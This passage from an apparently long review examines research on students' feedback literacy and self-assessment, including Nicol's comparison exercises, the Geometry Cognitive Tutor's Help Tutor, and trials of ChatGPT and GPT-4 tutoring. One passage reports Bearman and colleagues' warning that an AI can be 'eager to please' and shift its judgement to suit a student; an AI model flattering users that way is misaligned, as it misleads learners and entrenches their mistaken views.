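Writing about feedback also doesn't show that a student has used it. To illustrate commitment to improvement, Hoo and colleagues quote one passage from a student who had planned in the first journal to choose words more carefully. In the third round, a teammate complained about the student's words again. The student admitted putting little effort into the plan and resolved to do better.

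The course did collect the data for a more direct test. Every student had a self-rating and several ratings from teammates, on the same scale, at three points in the semester. If students were learning to see their own teamwork as others saw it, their self-ratings should have moved closer to their teammates' ratings. Hoo and colleagues do not report whether they did. Teammates' ratings are an imperfect standard, because people may be generous to each other, but the comparison would have been a better measure of judgement than the number of passages in a journal.

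### Practising on feedback from AI

Later studies have used generative AI to give students more feedback to practise on. *Fostering feedback literacy by scaffolding self-regulated feedback* (Gu, Chen and Yan, 2026) compared two first-year English classes in Guangdong, China, with 118 students in all. Three times in a semester, one class got comments on their writing from ChatGPT-4o, while students in the other class reviewed each other's work. Both classes then reflected on their writing and revised it.

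Gu and colleagues conclude that AI improved feedback literacy slightly more than peers did, by 0.17 points on a six-point questionnaire (p = 0.049). The evidence for this is weak. The AI class's average rose by 0.08 points and the peer class's by 0.01. The 0.17 figure comes from a statistical adjustment for starting scores, and the AI class had started 0.20 points higher. Students' timetables determined which class they were in, and when groups already differ, this kind of adjustment can make part of the existing difference look like an effect of the teaching. The researchers also dropped the questions about giving feedback, understandably, because the AI class did not give any, but this left out the skill that only the peer class had practised.

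The interviews are more informative, though only nine students from each class took part. One student challenged ChatGPT when it wrongly flagged a grammar error in her essay, and its reply acknowledged the mistake. In the peer class, one student said that she did not judge a classmate's comments because they were friends. So AI may sometimes be easier to disagree with than a classmate. But another student in the AI class said, "I just let it do the thinking for me," and worried that her own skills would get worse. Gu and colleagues did not test whether either class became better at judging writing.

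In *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, Dai (2026) assigned 120 undergraduate English majors to four groups, all of which used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, for feedback on their writing. One group had no extra training. A second followed a "feedback literacy script", which guided them in understanding, selecting and applying the AI's suggestions. A third did a calibration activity, in which they worked on the gap between their assessment of their writing and its actual quality. The fourth did both. Over six weeks, students completed one task without AI, two with it, and a final one without it.

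The script mainly helped students write better, take up more useful suggestions and revise more deeply. The calibration activity had the clearest effect on how accurately students assessed their own work, and it also reduced overconfidence. Students who did both made the largest gains in writing quality and kept them best on the final, unassisted test, but they judged their own work no more accurately than students who did only the calibration activity.

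This matters for the whole literature on feedback literacy. Most of the courses that Little and colleagues reviewed hoped that students who engaged better with feedback would also become better judges, and Dai's results suggest that judgement needs practice of its own. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention that the trained groups received, but attention alone would not easily explain why the two kinds of training improved different things. The study needs repeating with other students and over a longer period. (Yao (2026), in *Effects of feedback literacy scripts and a second-rater mechanism on EAP writing*, tested a similar script, but on 100 writers simulated by a language model, which cannot show what students would learn.)

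The effects of practice without training are harder to interpret. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) analysed 2,988 cases in which Estonian undergraduates wrote a reflective essay, got feedback from an AI tool of their choice and assessed how helpful it was. Students usually found the feedback helpful. About a tenth found it unhelpful, and this became more common towards the end of the semester, perhaps because students had become more discerning or were just tired of the exercise. Karjus and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how many of the essays students had probably written unaided, which matters because a student who asks one AI to assess an essay written by another gets little practice in judging their own work.

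### Whether the problem lies with the student

If a student doesn't use comments that arrive after the last essay of a module, and the next module is on a different subject, the course is at least as much to blame as the student. Critics of feedback literacy say the concept hides this by treating a problem of course design, power and relationships as a shortcoming of the individual student. Carless, who had helped write the framework that made the concept popular, examined it critically with Nieminen in *Feedback literacy* (Nieminen and Carless, 2022).

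Little and colleagues summarise two other critics who stress the student's context. Chong (2021) argues that engagement with feedback depends on things like the materials, the language used, and relationships with teachers and peers. Gravett (2022) emphasises culture, physical and digital objects, and personal experience. More recently, *Unpacking feedback literacy in EFL reading* also argues that Carless and Boud's framework can underplay task design, the teacher's role and the institution's culture.

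The literature on these interventions contains evidence for the objection. Winstone and colleagues cite a review by Jönsson (2013), which found that students struggle to use feedback that comes too late, lacks detail or seems too authoritative. A workshop for students will not fix any of these problems, or stop students from pretending to agree with powerful critics, as they did in the juries Webster watched.

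Defenders reply that they never meant to put all the responsibility on students. Little and colleagues say that educators and institutions must still provide good opportunities for feedback, and Davies (2026), in a review written for university teachers, treats the design of courses and assessments as central to feedback literacy. *Enabling and valuing feedback literacies*, an editorial introducing a set of articles on teachers, goes further by proposing "systemic feedback literacies", meaning how far a university's environment supports good feedback. It mentions staff on insecure contracts, rigid policies, and satisfaction surveys that reward teachers for what they provide rather than for what students do with it. The editorial thereby concedes most of the objection, but it stretches the word "literacy" so far that it might be clearer to talk about working conditions and course design.

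In practice, the two approaches overlap. Winstone and colleagues tested a workshop that left the rest of the course unchanged, while Hoo and colleagues studied a course with three similar tasks in a row, so students could use what they learned from one in the next. If the students in that course improved, better feedback literacy and a better-designed course could both have contributed. The objection is strongest against measuring feedback literacy only by questionnaire. In one item, Gu and colleagues asked students how often they check whether their work is better after acting on comments, so students who never get to revise anything will score low on that item, however capable they are.

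In *Student self-assessment*, Nieminen and Boud (2025) analysed 28 earlier reviews of research and found four ways of discussing self-assessment: as a clinical intervention, as a practice that depends on context and relationships, as a performance, and as a practice with a role in society. They argue that this research promotes a reflective, rational and autonomous learner but often hides the actual self doing the assessing.

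Their history of the field helps to explain how this happened. Researchers were already comparing the marks students gave themselves with teachers' marks in 1932, and in the 1970s they hoped that students' marks might replace teachers' marks. Students' marks proved too inaccurate for this, and students had an obvious incentive to inflate them. Researchers kept making the comparison, but now because students who misjudged their own work would make poor decisions about what to study next. In medical education, some went on to doubt that people can judge their own abilities at all, a view that leads to dropping self-assessment.

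The newer purpose is a good reason to keep measuring accuracy, since a student who wrongly thinks an essay is finished will stop working on it. But Nieminen and Boud are right that a number leaves out a lot. For instance, it can show that a student marked an essay two points too low, but not why, which a teacher needs to know to help.

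## Exercises in which students compare work and write their own feedback

David Nicol, a professor at the University of Glasgow's business school, has developed a teaching method in which students write feedback on their own work before a teacher comments on it. Their feedback can include the reasons that a self-assigned mark leaves out.

### Nicol's theory of internal feedback

Nicol (2021) argues in *The power of internal feedback* that students generate feedback by comparing what they know with other information, such as a textbook, a classmate's answer or a memory of earlier work. They do this all the time, often without noticing. For example, a student who looks up a method halfway through a problem and then changes their working has given themselves feedback.

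In Nicol's theory, a teacher's comments are just another thing students can compare their work with. Students learn from the comment "poor structure" when they compare it with their essay and see which paragraphs are out of place. Sadler had already argued that information counts as feedback only if it is used, but Nicol goes further and treats all feedback as internal. This definition is so broad that the theory is hard to test, since almost anything a student learns from a book could count as feedback.

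In *Guide learning by activating students' inner feedback*, Nicol (2021) advises teachers to have students do some work, compare it with chosen material, and show what they found by writing about it, discussing it or changing the work. Teachers should use their own comments sparingly, after students have made the other comparisons. Over time, students should choose comparison material for each other, which would be a form of fading.

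### One exercise in order

Nicol and Kushwah (2023), in *Shifting feedback agency to students by having them write their own feedback*, tried this with three final-year economics students, whom they call Alex, Blake and Cameron. Each had already drafted a literature review for a dissertation. The exercise had four steps:

1. The students compared two published literature reviews with each other and wrote down three things that made both of them good. The published reviews covered different topics from the students' own, so that the students would concentrate on the writing.
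2. They compared each published review with their own draft, ranked all three, and wrote down what they would improve.
3. They wrote requests for any feedback they still wanted.
4. They read their supervisor's comments and revised.

The supervisor wrote her first comments before seeing what the students had written, so Nicol and Kushwah could compare the two.

Alex noticed that the published reviews kept relating earlier research to their authors' own approach, while hers only collected it. She decided to rewrite almost all of her review. The supervisor's comments on her writing made the same main point in less detail. The supervisor also made five comments on the economics, which Alex had not covered because the exercise didn't ask her to.

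Blake found similar weaknesses but could not always tell what a difference meant. Her review defined its terms at greater length than the published ones, and she wrote that she was "not sure what to make of this". Cameron wrote 3,093 words in the first comparison, while the others wrote 187 and 256. She later ranked her own draft above both published reviews, which came from leading journals.

The accuracy of Cameron's ranking matters a lot if the aim is to judge one's own work well, though Nicol and Kushwah say it is not the issue because ranking made her think in depth about her work. Her ranking may have been justified, since her draft was very good and she was judging it as part of a dissertation, but they report no independent ranking to compare with hers. All three students improved their reviews, but by then they had also read the supervisor's comments, so the study cannot show how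 much the comparisons contributed.

### How closely students' comments matched a teacher's

In *Making internal feedback explicit*, Nicol and McCallum (2022) analysed the writing of 41 of the 139 students on a first-year accounting course at a British university. The students first worked out criteria for a good essay by discussing old ones, then wrote a 500-word essay. Each student reviewed three other essays and, after each one, wrote about their own. The second essay they reviewed was a strong one from the previous year, though they didn't know this. After the third, they ranked all four essays, including their own. Finally, they read comments from two classmates and wrote about their own essay once more.

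The teacher also commented on every essay for the research, but the students never saw these comments. The table shows how many students found all the areas for improvement that the teacher identified.

| After comparing their essay with | Students who had matched the teacher (of 41) |
|---|---|
| one classmate's essay | 7 |
| the strong essay as well | 19 |
| a second classmate's essay as well | 27 |
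| two classmates' comments as well | 37 |

All 41 students also wrote something the teacher had not, such as how a reader might respond to the essay or another way to organise it.

This is impressive for students in their first semester, but the measure favours them. They wrote between 2.5 and 12 times as much feedback as the teacher, and someone who lists many possible faults is more likely to include the right ones. Students and teacher also worked from the same four criteria. The 41 students had all completed every stage, so they may have been more diligent than the rest of the class. Nicol and McCallum conclude that classmates' comments added little, yet ten of the 37 matched the teacher only after reading those comments.

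The ranking is closer to a test of self-assessment accuracy, and the students did much worse on it. Of the 38 who ranked the essays, 32 ranked every essay correctly except their own. So these students could find most of the faults a teacher would find in their essay and still misjudge how good it was compared with others. Nicol and McCallum suggest that the students focused on particular features instead of comparing whole essays.

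Nicol and McCallum's study had no control group, and students did not revise their essays. The researchers mention early results from a follow-up in which 70% of students got a higher grade for a second draft after comparing their first with classmates' essays, but some would probably have improved just by redrafting. It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement in *Flipped Feedback*, which studies a course where students assess their draft against a rubric and predict its grade before they request comments. Their marks were higher than those of earlier cohorts, but those cohorts may have differed in other ways. Higher marks also don't show that students predicted their grades more accurately.

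Other studies have tested which materials students should use for comparison. In *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison* (2018), researchers in Belgium randomly assigned 40 business students either to score sample essays against criteria or to pick the better essay in a series of pairs. Students who compared pairs commented relatively more on content and structure when they suggested improvements, but they did not write significantly better essays themselves. In *Do Students Generate Better Self-Feedback by Comparing their Work*, students got better final grades when they compared their reports with exemplars than with criteria. But Nicol and Kushwah cite an earlier experiment by Lipnevich and colleagues (2014) in which students who had only a rubric improved most. The best material to compare with probably depends on the task.

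*Calibrating Assessment Literacy Through Benchmarking Tasks* is the largest of these studies to look at accuracy, covering about 500 students a semester for four semesters. Before their own work was due, students judged sample texts against the criteria it would be marked on. Those who completed the exercise got better results, and how well students judged the samples was related to how they assessed themselves. The exercise may not be the cause, since more capable or conscientious students might do well at all of these things.

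### Using AI in the comparison

BILT's *Active feedback using ChatGPT* explains that a chatbot can help with such exercises by producing something for students to compare their work with, or by asking questions that guide the comparison.

Jennifer Rose, who teaches accounting at the University of Manchester, proposed the first use in *ChatGPT as a teaching tool, not a cheating tool* (2023). Students decide whether ChatGPT's answer or their own is better and why, find two points in ChatGPT's answer that could improve their work, and say what their own answer could add to ChatGPT's. For the second use, Rose's *Student prompt for creating self-feedback GenAI* sets up a chatbot as a coach. Students give the chatbot the assignment brief but not their work. It asks four questions, one at a time, about how their work compares with material they have chosen, then puts their answers, in their own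 words, into a table.

Suppose a first-year student writes this paragraph:

> Congestion charges are a good way to reduce traffic. When drivers have to pay, less of them will come into the city centre, which is better for everyone. It also cuts pollution, which effects people's health. Therefore all cities should have a congestion charge.

A student asks an AI to correct a paragraph about a charge on drivers. The AI changes "less" to "fewer" and "effects" to "affects", and the student accepts both changes. The grammar is better, but the paragraph still says that the charge is better for everyone, including drivers who cannot afford it. A good AI would probably point this out if asked about the argument. The student would then fix that sentence without having had to look for the fault, and might overstate the case again in the next essay. One workflow at the University of Queensland has students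 select which suggestions to use, which at least gives them a decision to make.

In a comparison exercise, the student first writes down what seems weakest, perhaps "needs more facts". The student then asks the AI for a paragraph on a different question, such as whether a city should make its buses free, so there is little to copy:

Free buses would probably help people on low incomes most, since they are least likely to own a car. They might not reduce traffic much, because many new passengers would otherwise have walked. A city that mainly wants less traffic could do better by running more buses.

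Comparing the two, the student writes that the AI's paragraph considers who would benefit and how the plan might fail, while their own just says "everyone". They also notice that the AI gives no evidence about people who would have walked. They delete "which is better for everyone" and rewrite the ending:

> The charge would be hardest on people with low incomes who have to drive, so a city should improve its buses first.

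The student sees the teacher's comments only at this point. They ask for evidence from a real city and correct the grammar. The student was right about the facts and found the overstatement by comparing, but missed the grammar errors altogether, so the list of corrections worked better for grammar.

### Proposals for developing judgement with AI

*Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* (Bearman, Tai and colleagues, 2024) makes three proposals. Students can judge what an AI produces, for example by checking its answer against a source they know to be reliable. They can judge how they use AI, including whether their prompts work and whether they should use it for the task at all. They can also have the AI assess their judgement. A student might score an essay against a rubric, ask the AI to score it too, and work out why the scores differ.

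Bearman and colleagues point out that this exercise can be useful even when the AI is wrong. Students can learn by arguing against a dubious judgement, and may find it easier to contradict a chatbot than a teacher. But Bearman and colleagues warn that an AI can be "eager to please" and change its answer to suit the user. A student who persuades the AI of a mistaken view could become more confident in it, so the exercise needs a standard that doesn't change when the student objects.

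*Generative artificial intelligence as an enabler of student feedback engagement* (Zhan, Boud and colleagues, 2025) divides the use of AI feedback into asking for it, making sense of it and acting on it. The paper illustrates this with two students who used ChatGPT 3.5 to improve practice essays for an English test. Student A asked a vague question, got comments he considered useless, and copied ChatGPT's revision. Student B asked how to reach a particular score for grammar, questioned the reply, checked its sources with Google, and looked at whether each change improved her essay.

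A newer model would probably give useful comments even if the question were vague, so skill in writing prompts may matter less than it did. Student A's copying would still be a problem. Zhan and colleagues recommend a cycle in which students identify their weaknesses and decide what feedback they need, monitor the exchange with the AI, and reflect on it afterwards. The first step makes students judge their work before the AI does. Zhan and colleagues' paper, like Bearman and colleagues', is conceptual, and the two students only illustrate the argument.

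In Hong Kong, researchers interviewed more than 40 students in education, medicine and science, and recorded what some of them thought as they used AI. Carless, in *Automated Feedback and Students' Competencies for Using GenAI Productively*, describes four competences that the project identified:

- Interactional competence: asking purposeful questions and following them up.
- Evaluative competence: checking and judging what the AI produces.
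- Self-reliance: keeping ownership of the work.
- Continuous learning about AI: keeping up with the tools and using them better over time.

Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what students think they need to do, but they don't measure how well students can do it. Carless thinks self-reliance is probably "mainly in the hands of students", though he adds that teachers can design assessments that discourage over-reliance. Assessment design may matter more than he suggests, since even a self-reliant student has little reason to judge a draft first if the course never requires it.

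### Whether a novice can judge a fluent answer

All these proposals expect students to develop judgement by judging AI answers, but students may already need judgement to do so. Bearman and colleagues acknowledge that learners who understand a subject poorly are the ones likely to rely uncritically on unsuitable answers. Blake could see that her review differed from the published ones but did not know whether the difference mattered. Cameron later said that the supervisor had found errors she had missed despite reading her dissertation many times.

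Still, choosing the better of two texts is easier than scoring one alone, and *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison* cites evidence that students' choices largely agree with experts'. Nicol and McCallum's first-year students also ranked other people's essays well. Students may not judge AI-written texts as well, though. A weak student essay often has clumsy sentences or no clear order, whereas an AI can put a poor argument into excellent prose, without the surface signs that novices may have relied on.

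One remedy is to add a more reliable source to the comparison. In eCampusOntario's *Inner Feedback…With ChatGPT's Help*, a version of Nicol's method, students compare their own work and ChatGPT's with a source that the teacher has checked. They treat ChatGPT's answer as an example of what someone might write, which may be no better than their own. The checked source helps only if students understand it, but a teacher can choose one at the right level.

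Students can also compare examples that differ clearly in quality. The Belgian researchers describe a study by Lin-Siegler and colleagues (2015) in which eleven- and twelve-year-olds saw either good and bad stories or only good ones. Those who saw both wrote better stories and more accurately identified what needed improvement in their own. An AI could write a good and a bad version of the same paragraph in seconds, though the teacher should check that the bad one has flaws worth noticing.

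These remedies give the teacher an important role at the start, when students know least. Later, the teacher could stop saying which example is better, and eventually let students find their own examples. None of the studies of Nicol's method described here tested such a sequence, although Alex reused the comparison questions, unprompted, to improve her thesis abstract.

### Care and trust

Winstone, Gravett and colleagues (2026), in *The care-full craft of feedback in an age of generative AI*, regard feedback as an encounter between people that depends on care, trust and a teacher's professional skill, and they object to treating it as a supply of comments. The group, which includes Bearman, does not reject AI but wants meaningful learning to remain the main goal. The University of Surrey's *AI could undermine meaningful learning unless feedback stays rooted in connection* summarises their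 recommendations, including a warning that more feedback is not necessarily better.

Some evidence suggests that the source of a comment matters. Bearman and colleagues cite experiments by Lipnevich and Smith (2009) in which students found identical comments more credible when they came from a human than from a computer. Those experiments long predate chatbots, and students' views may have changed since. But all of Nicol and Kushwah's students still wanted to hear from their supervisor, even though they had just written a good deal of feedback for themselves.

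Human feedback is not always caring, however. The architecture students Webster interviewed pretended to agree with their critics, and a teacher with a large class may have little time for each student. Zhan and colleagues cite studies in which students worried less about embarrassing themselves with a chatbot. Corbin, Tai and Flenady (2025) suggest that practising with AI could build students' confidence for more meaningful exchanges with people. CRADLE (2025), a research centre at Deakin University in Australia, recommends their paper to teachers. But CRADLE also accepts, in its *Manifesto for feedback in the age of artificial intelligence*, that feedback can be uncomfortable. Students who practise only with a chatbot may not learn to cope with that discomfort.

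Nicol's exercises could fit either view, depending on what happens to the time they save. If students find the obvious faults themselves, a supervisor can spend longer on the questions they cannot answer, as Blake's supervisor did. A university could also use the exercises to justify giving each supervisor more students. Alex, who had the least trouble finding her own faults, valued the supervisor partly as a trusted source who helped her "to trust my own self-feedback as well".

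## A geometry tutor that taught students to ask for help and rate themselves

Researchers tried to teach self-assessment with tutoring software well before students could show their work to a language model. In the early 2000s, Vincent Aleven, Ido Roll, Bruce McLaren and Kenneth Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University were studying how students used hints in a geometry program. Many students took hints before trying to work without them, while others kept guessing when they were plainly stuck. Students have to judge what they know to ask for help at the right moment, so the group built software to teach both skills.

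### How the Geometry Cognitive Tutor worked

Hundreds of American schools have used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes how the program follows a student's work one step at a time. It shows immediately whether each step is right, responds to common errors, and offers a series of hints on request. The hints become more specific, and the last one more or less gives the answer. Students can also look up theorems in a glossary.

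The program chooses problems for each student by estimating which skills they have mastered. It does this by knowledge tracing, which updates the probability that a student knows a skill after the first thing they do on each step. Suppose the program puts the chance that a student knows a certain theorem at 50%. It assumes that students who know the theorem get the step right 90% of the time, and that the others guess right 20% of the time. A right answer then raises the estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. (The full method also allows for the chance that the student has just learned the theorem.)

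A student who asks for a hint before answering loses as much credit as one who answers wrong. This gives unsure students a reason to guess first, since they lose nothing by it.

The program's logs showed that students often used help poorly. When they asked for hints, they went to the last one 82% of the time. After several errors in a row on a step, they were more likely to try again than to ask for help, and they hardly ever opened the glossary. Roll, Aleven and colleagues, in *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, cite an analysis in which 30% of all actions were repeated hint requests, made too quickly for the student to have read the hints. Going to the last hint may sometimes have been sensible, though. Koedinger and colleagues think that a few students used it as a worked example, and a study of the logs found that students who spent longer on it tended to learn more.

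### The Help Tutor

The group's first response was the Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry program that commented on how students used help. It relied on a model of good help-seeking that the researchers wrote by hand as a set of rules. Under these rules, students should take enough time to read problems and hints. They should seek help if a step is unfamiliar, if they are unsure what to do, or if they have made an error they can't fix. A student who half remembers a theorem should look in the glossary, while one who finds the step quite new should ask for a hint, which is specific to the problem.

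At first, the model required students to take their time over every step. The researchers found in the logs that students who worked fast on steps they had mastered learned a lot, so they revised the model to allow this.

When a student broke a rule, the Help Tutor displayed a message. One began "Perhaps you should ask for a hint", and another included the warning that "hurrying through these steps may lead to later errors". The tutor never praised students for using help well, which Koedinger and colleagues later regretted. Because the messages appeared only after mistakes in help-seeking, students who improved would see fewer of them, a simple form of fading.

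Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011), in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, report two classroom studies, with 58 and 67 students. (The project's page lists 60 and 84, perhaps because it includes students who did not finish.) In both studies, the comparison group used the ordinary geometry program. In the first, the other group used the same program with only the Help Tutor added. The Help Tutor's model classed 17% of students' actions as errors in seeking help, and students who made more of these errors improved less in geometry (r = −0.42). The model therefore identified behaviour related to learning, but the correlation does not show that this behaviour caused the difference in improvement.

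### Predicting success before trying a problem

The second study, in early 2006, added a lesson on seeking help, with video examples, and a separate program called the Self-Assessment Tutor. Roll, Aleven and colleagues describe this program in *Metacognitive practice makes perfect* as a way to make students' judgements more accurate.

Before their first problem on a new theorem, students rated how well they could apply it. They then tried the problem and reflected on whether their prediction had been right. The problem gave them a quick and fairly objective check on their rating, which is much easier to arrange in geometry than in essay-writing. These sessions took up about a tenth of students' time and came just before they practised the same skills in the main program, so students could judge their need for help without also having to solve a long problem.

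Students who had the whole package became more likely to ask for a hint instead of making another error. Roll and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were more aware of when they needed help. The evidence is indirect, because some of the Help Tutor's messages included this advice, and students can follow it without getting better at judging what they know.

### What lasted after the messages stopped

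While the Help Tutor was running, students in both studies made fewer help-seeking errors, asked for the last hint less often and spent longer reading. But its messages did not change what students did first on a new step, before any message had appeared. Koedinger and colleagues thought this might mean that students were complying with the messages without internalizing the advice.

Later data from the second study were more encouraging. The package covered two geometry units a month apart, and all students used the ordinary program between and after them. In the month after the study, students who had received the package spent an average of 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds in the comparison group, so at least one habit lasted after the messages stopped. They also seemed to stop at earlier hints, though this difference could more easily be due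 to chance (p = 0.06). In *Help Helps, but only so Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues later described the benefit as more deliberate use of help.

The habit did not carry over to paper tests, where some questions came with optional hints and students from the Help Tutor groups used them no better than other students. In the second study, the Help Tutor students gave better answers about what a student should do in imagined situations, such as when the program rejects an answer the student thought was right. The first study, which had no lesson on help-seeking, found no such gain. The lesson may well have taught students the right answers without making them want to act on them. In interviews, students often agreed with the Help Tutor's comments but disliked getting them.

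Neither study found any difference in how much geometry students learned. The researchers had hoped that students who used help better would learn faster in later units, but could not measure this because of technical problems.

Roll and colleagues consider several explanations for the lack of any gain in geometry. The change in behaviour may have been too small, but then they would have expected at least a slight trend in the scores, which were nearly equal. Students who don't care about geometry may misuse hints and learn little, in which case correcting their use of hints would not help much. The explanation I find most useful for later AI tutors is that the Help Tutor could check how long a hint stayed on the screen, but not how the student understood it.

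Another experiment with the same geometry program supports this. When the program made students name the theorem behind each step and checked their answers, they did better on questions designed to catch shallow reasoning.

The design of the lessons may matter too. Koedinger and colleagues analysed a year of data from middle-school classes to see which students "gamed" the software, for instance by guessing repeatedly or clicking through hints. Differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, compared with 16% for differences between students. These figures could support critics of feedback literacy, who object to blaming students for the faults of a badly designed course.

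### Showing students the software's estimate

The Geometry Cognitive Tutor kept an estimate of what each student knew, and students could learn by comparing it with their own estimate. An open learner model displays such an estimate, often as bars that grow as the student masters each skill. Long and Aleven (2013) report in *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model* that experienced users of Cognitive Tutors looked at these bars often but did not actively use them to reflect.

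Long and Aleven therefore hid the bars until students had judged themselves. After each problem in a program for solving linear equations, students rated from 1 to 7 how well they could solve problems at that level. They also said whether they had mastered the level's skills and picked the skill they knew least well. They could then click a button and watch the bars move to the software's new estimate.

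Sixty-two seventh-graders at a public school in Pittsburgh used the program for five class periods. Long and Aleven randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed in whether students got the display and its questions and whether they could choose which level to work on next. They analysed results from the 56 students who finished. On tests before and after using the program, students rated their confidence on each equation before solving it. Self-assessment error in the table is the average squared gap between confidence and score, so lower is better.

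| Group | Equations, before → after | Concepts, before → after | Self-assessment error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display and choice of level | 0.44 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.52 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Display only | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| Choice of level only | 0.36 → 0.63 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.15 → 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.49 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Students who had the display scored significantly higher on the final test overall (p = 0.031), mainly because they did better on questions about concepts. They also needed less help from the program. But the groups with the display were already ahead on concept questions at the start, by about half as much as at the end. The starting differences were not statistically significant, but in such small groups they could still have affected the result.

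The display made no significant difference to self-assessment accuracy, and the group with neither feature finished with the smallest error. Students were already fairly accurate, which left little room for improvement. Judging themselves may still have helped them learn by making them think about their mistakes. Students got both the questions and the bars or neither, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

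A second experiment, with about 240 students, did not confirm that the display helped on its own. It helped students learn to solve equations only when they also shared control over which problems to do. This makes sense, because a student who finds out they are weak at equations with brackets can use that information if they are allowed to practise those equations next.

### Training college students to predict their learning

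A more recent project at the University of Illinois tried to directly train students' calibration, which is how well they predict what they have learned. The university's School of Information Sciences explains in *A Metacognitive Calibration Intervention Powered by Fair and Private Machine Learning* that college students do much of their studying alone but get few chances to learn how to manage it, especially early enough to improve before major exams. Some chatbots now coach students through conversation to manage their own learning, but this project focused on calibration.

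*Learning Behaviors Mediate the Effect of AI-powered Support for Metacognitive Calibration* (Lee, Stinar and colleagues, 2025) tested the resulting AI tool in a randomised trial with 133 people in a college-level online learning environment. Among students who started out overconfident, calibration improved by 4.1% more with the tool than in the control group. The comparison with overconfident students who did not have the tool is useful because extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average anyway. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and concerns only part of the sample, so it needs repeating. Feedback of this general type does not always work. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, feedback on their thinking alongside an AI assistant made no significant difference to how accurately they predicted their test scores.

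The evidence on learning was somewhat stronger. Learning gains were 8.9% higher with the tool than without it (p = 0.019), and this comparison included students who were not overconfident.

Lee and colleagues also found that differences in how students studied statistically accounted for at least part of the gain. This fits the theory behind the tool, that students who know what they haven't learned will study differently. However, the trial randomly assigned students to the tool, not to ways of studying, so something else about the students could explain why those who studied in certain ways learned more. The tool might also have prompted better study habits directly, without first making students better at predicting what they had learned.

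## GPT-4 in Turkish mathematics classes, and learners who misjudged what they had learned

Students can ask a general chatbot for an answer directly, whereas the Geometry Cognitive Tutor made them click through a series of hints to reach it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how this direct access affects learning at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. It is best known for its test scores, but the researchers also asked students how well they thought they had done.

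### Three ways to practise

Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in the 9th, 10th and 11th grades took part. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

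Each class practised in one of three ways:

- The control group used textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base group also had a chat window like ChatGPT's, running on GPT-4. Its instructions were to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's requests carefully.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same window and model, but with much longer instructions and material from the school's teachers.

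The school places students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out. The three groups should therefore have been similar at the start.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reproduces GPT Tutor's instructions for one problem, in which students find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions include the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it. Under these instructions, the tutor should ask to see the student's work before helping, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution. If a student has not started, the tutor should ask what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student thinks the slope is 2, a mistake the teachers expected, it should warn them that the equation is not yet in the form that shows the slope.

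A student who has to say where they are stuck is already assessing their own work a little. But GPT Tutor, like GPT Base, told students whether an answer was right, and its instructions did not include asking them to judge the answer first. The instructions also did not include gradually reducing help before each exam, when it was unavailable.

### Scores with and without the AI

The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the published estimates, which adjust for things like students' earlier grades.

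| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 64 | 32 |

In practice sessions, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, but the GPT Base group scored 17% lower. Because the control group's average was low, that 17% was a loss of about five marks out of a hundred. A simpler comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or about 11%. The harm from GPT Base is fairly well supported, but its size is less certain than the 17% figure suggests.

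GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that students did worse on exam problems like those where it tended to make reasoning errors, as would be expected if those errors had misled them. They think students were copying answers. In the first session, about two-thirds of students' opening messages to GPT Base either repeated the problem or asked for the answer. By the fourth session, the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was the student's own attempt at an answer.

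GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and also withheld them from students, so the experiment cannot show how much each safeguard contributed. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but students could still copy from them. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering". Companies have since built chatbots to guide learners in more elaborate ways, and other researchers have run trials lasting a whole course.

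### What the students believed

After each exam, students answered five questions. The table shows how each AI group's answers differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Question | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| How much did you learn from the whole session? | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| How well did you do in this quiz? | −0.02 | +0.13* |
| How useful was the practice for the quiz? | +0.11 | +0.27* |
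| How long did the quiz take you? | −0.1 minutes | +1.0 minutes* |
| How much quiz time would you give up to have the AI's help? | +2.2 minutes* | +3.7 minutes* |

For the first three questions, students chose one of five answers, such as "Excellent" or "Below Average". The figures are estimates, in standard deviations, of how far opinion shifted. A shift of 0.13 is small. If half the control group rated their performance as average or better, about 55% of the GPT Tutor group would.

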